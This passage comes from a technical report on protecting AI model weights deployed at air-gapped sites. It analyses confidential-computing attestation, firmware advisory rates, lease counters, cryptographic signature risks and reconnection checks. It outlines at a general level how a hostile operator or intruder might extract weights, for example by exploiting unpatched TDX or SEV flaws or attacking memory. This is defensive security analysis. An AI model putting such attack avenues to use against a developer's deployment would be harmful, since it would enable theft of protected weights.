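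|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-signed list, enforced by the broker | Stops it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Current AMD firmware and a required flag | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Tamper-evident seals | No effect | Show it afterwards | Show it afterwards | Show it afterwards |
| Tamper-responding enclosure with a second secret | Stops it if the broker requires the secret | Stops it unless someone defeats the sensors | Same | Same |
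| Guards independent of the operator | No effect | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it |
| Periodic inspection | No effect | May miss an altered module | Finds equipment still in place | Finds equipment still in place |

None of the physical measures stops Shen and Qin's software attack, which is another reason to leave Milan processors off the list.

### Guarded site or hostile operator

Many isolated sites are heavily guarded. A military site may have fences, vetted staff and a log of everyone who enters the server room, so an outside thief has little chance of spending even 15 minutes with a server. This is a reason to think physical attacks matter less at an air-gapped base than in a rented rack.

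Rezabek and colleagues make a related argument for trusting large cloud companies. A provider that tampered with its own servers would risk far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument also applies reasonably well to a bank, a hospital or a defence ministry in the developer's own country, because these customers have contracts, regulators and courts to fear. At such sites the likely thief is a single employee or an intruder, and a signed list, separate duties and a locked room deal with most of that risk.

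Cost and reputation are unlikely to deter a customer that wants the weights for itself, or that answers to a government that does. This group includes foreign military and intelligence customers, and locally run clouds in countries whose governments could compel the operator to cooperate. A state laboratory can easily afford a $1,000 attack and can buy an identical server to practise on. The risk to a customer's reputation matters only if someone might find out, and the physical security at a secure site also keeps out the developer's inspectors.

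On ships, in factories and at remote outposts, the operator may be honest, but nobody can guard the server all the time, so a tamper-responding enclosure is worth its maintenance cost.

If the operator might be hostile, the developer would need its own staff at the site, an enclosure it has tested against the attacks a well-equipped laboratory could carry out, or both. If the customer refuses, the developer should ship only a model whose theft it could tolerate.

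## What can still be trusted after months without contact

A developer with a model at an isolated site can't watch for any of these attacks. It has a record from the day it released the key, and it relies on a short argument: "the machine passed attestation when the key was released, so the weights are still protected." The argument needs at least eight premises to get from evidence about that day to a conclusion about today.

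| Premise | Does time alone weaken it? | What could detect a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | No, though someone could swap the chip | A new attestation, checked against the developer's list of chips |
| Its firmware has no known unpatched flaw | Yes, whenever the chip maker announces one | Current bulletins and collateral, which the site doesn't have |
| Its attestation key has not leaked | No, but attackers get more chances | Revocation, if someone reports the theft |
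| The measured software is still what runs | No, but unpatched bugs build up | A new attestation shows what started, not what an intruder changed in memory afterwards |
| That software enforces the lease | No | A hardware counter, compared with the permitted running time |
| The clock is sound | Not for elapsed time while the virtual machine runs; the date becomes less certain with each shutdown | A newly signed date from the developer |
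| Physical custody has held | No, but every day is another opportunity | Seals, enclosure records, guards' logs |
| The signature algorithms remain secure | No, but people learn more about how to break them | A public announcement, perhaps long after the first break |

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the eight premises, and they are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all of them hold (0.95⁸). In practice they are linked, because someone who spends an afternoon with an open server can both break custody and extract the attestation key. A failed premise also doesn't mean anyone took the weights, since a known flaw does no harm unless someone exploits it. The weights are therefore probably safer than 66% suggests, but the developer needs some other reason to think so, such as trust in the operator.

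### How quickly firmware goes out of date

The firmware premise is the easiest to measure because chip makers publish notices of flaws in their products. The table counts these notices by title, using Intel's list of advisories, the list on AMD's *Security is a Priority* page, and later notices from both companies.

| Notices | 2025 | 2026 | Period counted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, with TDX in the title | 6 | At least 5 | To August 11 |
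| AMD, with SEV in the title | 7 | At least 4 | To June 9, plus two later notices |
| NVIDIA, for the GPU display driver | At least 1 | At least 2 | January and May |

NVIDIA groups its bulletins by product, and the titles don't show which flaws matter in confidential mode, so the NVIDIA row isn't a count for confidential GPUs. The row includes an October 2025 bulletin listed in *2025 Bulletins* (a partial copy of NVIDIA's notices on another website) and the January bulletin covered in AhnLab's *NVIDIA (GPU Display Driver) Product January 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026). Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15 flaws in the May bulletin alone.

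Titles are a crude guide for the processors too. AMD's February bulletin on EPYC processors (2026) covers 19 numbered flaws and includes fixes to SEV-SNP firmware, but its title doesn't mention SEV. Titles can also overstate the number of flaws, since four of AMD's seven notices from 2025 are briefs, which AMD sometimes publishes when it thinks its products are unaffected. Intel (2026) says that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in confidential-computing firmware than Intel did from 2023 to 2025. But Intel is AMD's competitor, and the two companies had nearly the same number of notices in 2025.

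Intel announced flaws in the TDX module for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon servers on August 12, 2025, February 10, 2026 and August 11, 2026. These dates are 182 days apart, about the same pace as Intel's recoveries overall. At that pace, a fully patched site with these processors that loses contact on a random day has about three months, on average, before its firmware has a known flaw, and 180 days without contact are almost certain to include a new announcement.

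AMD publishes notices more often. Between January and June 2026, it released SEV-SNP bulletins on five dates, never more than 63 days apart, although not every bulletin applies to every processor. The latest, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes researchers' finding that a malicious hypervisor can make the security processor read out-of-date memory, so that a virtual machine's recent changes are lost.

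A dishonest site operator is well placed to exploit these flaws. The worst of the three that Intel (2026) disclosed in August could expose a virtual machine's data to someone with privileged control of the system software, and the operator has that control. Intel rates the attack as highly complex, but the operator has months to work on it. The operator's staff can also read Intel's bulletin off site, while the verifier behind the air gap still accepts the firmware as sound.

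The August notice also shows that a minimum recovery number in the release policy is not enough. Intel's fix for recovery 21 on these processors is TDX module version 1.5.24, but the August flaws affect version 1.5.28 and earlier. A site could therefore complete recovery 21 and still have all three flaws, so the developer should also set a minimum module version.

Some attacks have no corresponding patch level. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host infers a virtual machine's data from its use of shared caches. Intel recommends that software inside the virtual machine avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, so the developer has to include the fix in its image. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of AES encryption keys from the processor's power readings without extra equipment. AES is the usual cipher for large files, so the attack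 could target D. AMD says the technique needs access to the power-reading interface and refers to a supported SEV-SNP configuration. The developer should ask whether the attestation report shows that configuration.

### Old software inside the image

The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026, largely because AI tools became good at finding them. The site stack.watch counts 418 vulnerabilities across all NVIDIA products in 2026, up from 174 in 2025. Few of the AI-found flaws concern the firmware that protects confidential VMs, and Intel's TDX advisories show no similar jump.

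The surge matters more for the software in the developer's image, which includes an operating system, a GPU driver and an inference server. An isolated site can't update any of it without a delivery, and people at the site can reach the inference server by sending requests to the model. An August 2025 bulletin in *2025 Bulletins* covers nine flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, including some that could let an attacker run code remotely. An intruder who took over the inference server could probably read the weights from its memory. A new attestation would still pass, because the machine started from the approved image and nothing measured the intruder's code.

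Even honest operators may doubt that an isolated machine needs patches. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company that maintains air-gapped servers for a financial customer asked whether it had to fix a driver flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, since an attacker would need local access. The question is reasonable if the threat is a remote attacker, but an air gap doesn't remove the need for the patch when the model's developer has a possible adversary working at the site.

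### One site over a year

This example uses real announcements but an invented air-gapped site, which has one server with fifth-generation Xeon processors and NVIDIA GPUs. On December 5, 2025, the server passed attestation with every TDX fix Intel had published, and the developer granted a 60-day lease. No courier has visited the site since then.

| Time since release | Still proved | Only assumed | Unknown |
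|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (December 6, 2025) | On December 5, a genuine chip with current firmware started the approved image | Custody, the attestation key and the running software have held for a day | Whether anyone has an unpublished attack |
| 30 days (January 4, 2026) | The same fact about December 5 | The same things have held for 30 days, and the software is counting down the lease | Also, whether the server has restarted, and why |
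| 180 days (June 3, 2026) | The same fact about December 5 | The software shut down the model around day 60 | Also, whether anyone has used the flaws that Intel announced on day 67 |
| 365 days (December 5, 2026) | The same fact about December 5, if the developer kept its own dated record | The model has stayed off, and the broker has refused to release its key again | Also, whether anyone has used the August flaws or can forge signatures |

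The developer's proof doesn't get stronger over time, because nothing new arrives from the site. By day 180 the developer also knows that one of the proof's premises is false, because Intel (2026) rates one of its two February advisories on the TDX module as high severity and the site can't have received the fix.

Because of the 60-day lease, the readable weights left memory a week before Intel announced the February flaws, if the software worked as intended. With a one-year lease, they would have stayed in memory for 298 days after the announcement.

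But an expired lease doesn't remove the encrypted files or the wrapping key from the site. The operator could restart the server with its flawed TDX module and try to pass off another image to the broker as the approved one. The broker should keep its own record of the lease and refuse every request after it expires. Attacking the model server alone would then not be enough to obtain D.

### If someone can forge the signatures

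Every certificate, revocation list and policy in this system depends on a digital signature. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the companies say they do not immediately threaten the public.

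The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, but it says that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are safe. The algorithms in those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the findings. He advises people to assume that the findings affect anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key cryptography. Intel's attestation uses an elliptic-curve signature called ECDSA, and AMD's certificate chain uses both families.

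If Prince is right, someone who learned the method might eventually forge a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, without opening a server or stealing an attestation key. An isolated site can keep trusting an algorithm for months after everyone else has stopped, although time itself doesn't weaken the mathematics.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported a new attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. The attack therefore probably doesn't put the encrypted weights themselves at risk.

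The keys are more exposed, because the developer encrypts K with the broker's public key before sending it, often using RSA or elliptic curves. In the advisory that Tsai quotes, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A site operator can do this without intercepting anything, because couriers deliver the encrypted key and the encrypted weights to the site. Switching to a stronger algorithm later won't protect copies the operator has already made. The developer should use post-quantum encryption for every new key delivery and assume that earlier deliveries may become readable.

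#### Replacing root certificates behind an air gap

A site can replace some of its cryptography by courier, but not all of it.

| What needs replacing | Can a courier bring the replacement? |
|---|---|
| The verifier's copies of the chip makers' root certificates | Yes, usually in a new image |
| The developer's policy-signing key | Yes, if the site can authenticate the new one |
| The chips' attestation keys | Only if the chip maker can change them with a firmware update |
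| Encrypted keys delivered earlier | No, because the operator may have copies |

The root certificates belong in the measured image so that the operator can't substitute others. Updating them changes the image, so the developer has to approve the new one and replace any sealed keys.

A new root certificate has no effect until the chips have keys it can certify. Intel says it is the first processor maker to build post-quantum-ready cryptography into its platforms, but its recovery guidance describes only ECDSA attestation. A developer should ask each chip maker whether servers already at customers' sites can get post-quantum attestation keys. If they can't, the sites will need new processors and possibly new GPUs.

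The site must also be able to tell a real replacement root certificate from a forged one. If the developer signs the new certificate with its old elliptic-curve key and the operator can forge that signature, the operator can install its own root certificate and approve any machine. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, so nobody at the site can tell when an old signature stopped being reliable.

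Before the site is isolated, the developer can put two public keys in the image, one conventional and one post-quantum, and have the verifier accept a new root certificate only if both signatures are valid. Requiring both also protects the site if the newer algorithm is broken first. Anthropic's July research significantly weakened HAWK, which is a candidate post-quantum signature scheme but not an established standard. A site without a second key should get its new root certificates in a server that the developer has checked in its own workshop.

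Military sites have less time to decide. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators of national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant encryption faster and to build systems that can change algorithms, ahead of a January 1 deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If a site loses contact now for a year, the developer's servers might no longer accept its old signatures when it reconnects.

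### Reconnecting

When contact returns, people at the site will want to install the missing updates and restart the model. That could overwrite logs and change the counters, so the developer should ask them to work in this order:

1. Someone copies the logs and reads the counters before anyone restarts or updates the server. The developer's inspector checks the seals.
2. The developer's own verifier, using current collateral, sends a nonce and checks new evidence from the server.
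3. An administrator installs the updates, and the developer checks the server again.
4. The developer compares the logs and counters with the lease and the site's power records.
5. If the results are satisfactory, the developer issues new keys and a new lease.

The site's verifier shouldn't do the check in step 2, because it is out of date too. In August, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw that could make the library that verifies TDX quotes leave out details customers need to judge a platform. An earlier bug made the same library omit some security advisories from its results, so a policy that refuses machines with particular advisories could have accepted one of those machines.

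The evidence in step 2 will probably show the expected chip and image with old firmware. That is useful, but the old firmware may have a flaw that lets the operator forge it, so the developer shouldn't release a key yet. The check in step 3 is stronger because the server must sign with a key for the new patch level. For AMD servers, bulletins such as *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* list the minimum microcode version that a patched server should report.

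A check can fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that its Hopper GPUs can fail attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently switches off a faulty memory channel. GPU drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change. Before accusing the operator of tampering, the developer should find out whether anyone has repaired the GPU.

#### Comparing the records

Suppose contact returns after 180 days, and the software incremented a hardware counter once an hour during a 60-day lease. The counter should have gone up by no more than 1,440. The TPM shows three restarts, and the site's power records show three outages. The broker should have released D four times, once at the beginning and once after each outage.

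If the broker's log lists six releases, two need an explanation. The virtual machine may have crashed and restarted while the server kept running, and the TPM wouldn't count that. Or the operator may have started a second copy. The virtual machine's own logs might show which happened, if the operator hasn't deleted them.

The developer learns more from records that disagree than from records that match. An attack on the memory bypasses the software that writes the logs, so the lease counter can have the expected value even if the operator has D. The operator would probably have to shut the machine down to install equipment on the memory bus, and the TPM would count the restart, but the operator could blame a power cut.

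#### What new keys can protect

New keys do little to protect a model already at the site, because an operator who has the old D and a copy of the old files can still decrypt them.

Replacement protects the next model if the developer changes everything the operator might have learned. That includes K, the credentials that connect the broker to its HSM, and the approved-list entry for any server whose attestation key may have leaked. The developer may prefer to replace a suspect server, because a firmware update can't undo the theft of a chip's root secret.

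#### Why the checks can't rule out a copy

No check at reconnection can show that nobody copied the weights, because copying a file doesn't change the original and can leave the chip, the image and the counters looking the same as before.

Passing the checks should make the developer only slightly more confident. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the operator copied the weights, and that the checks would expose three thefts out of ten. An honest site always passes. After a clean result, the chance of theft is

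(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 3.6%.

The numbers are illustrative, but the small change is typical of checks that miss most thefts. If the checks exposed nine out of ten thefts, the figure would fall to about 0.5%. A tamper-responding enclosure or an independent guard during the gap could improve the odds that much, but a more thorough attestation afterwards probably couldn't. The developer therefore has to judge the months without contact mostly by what it knows about the operator and the building, and should use that judgement to decide whether to send the site its next model.
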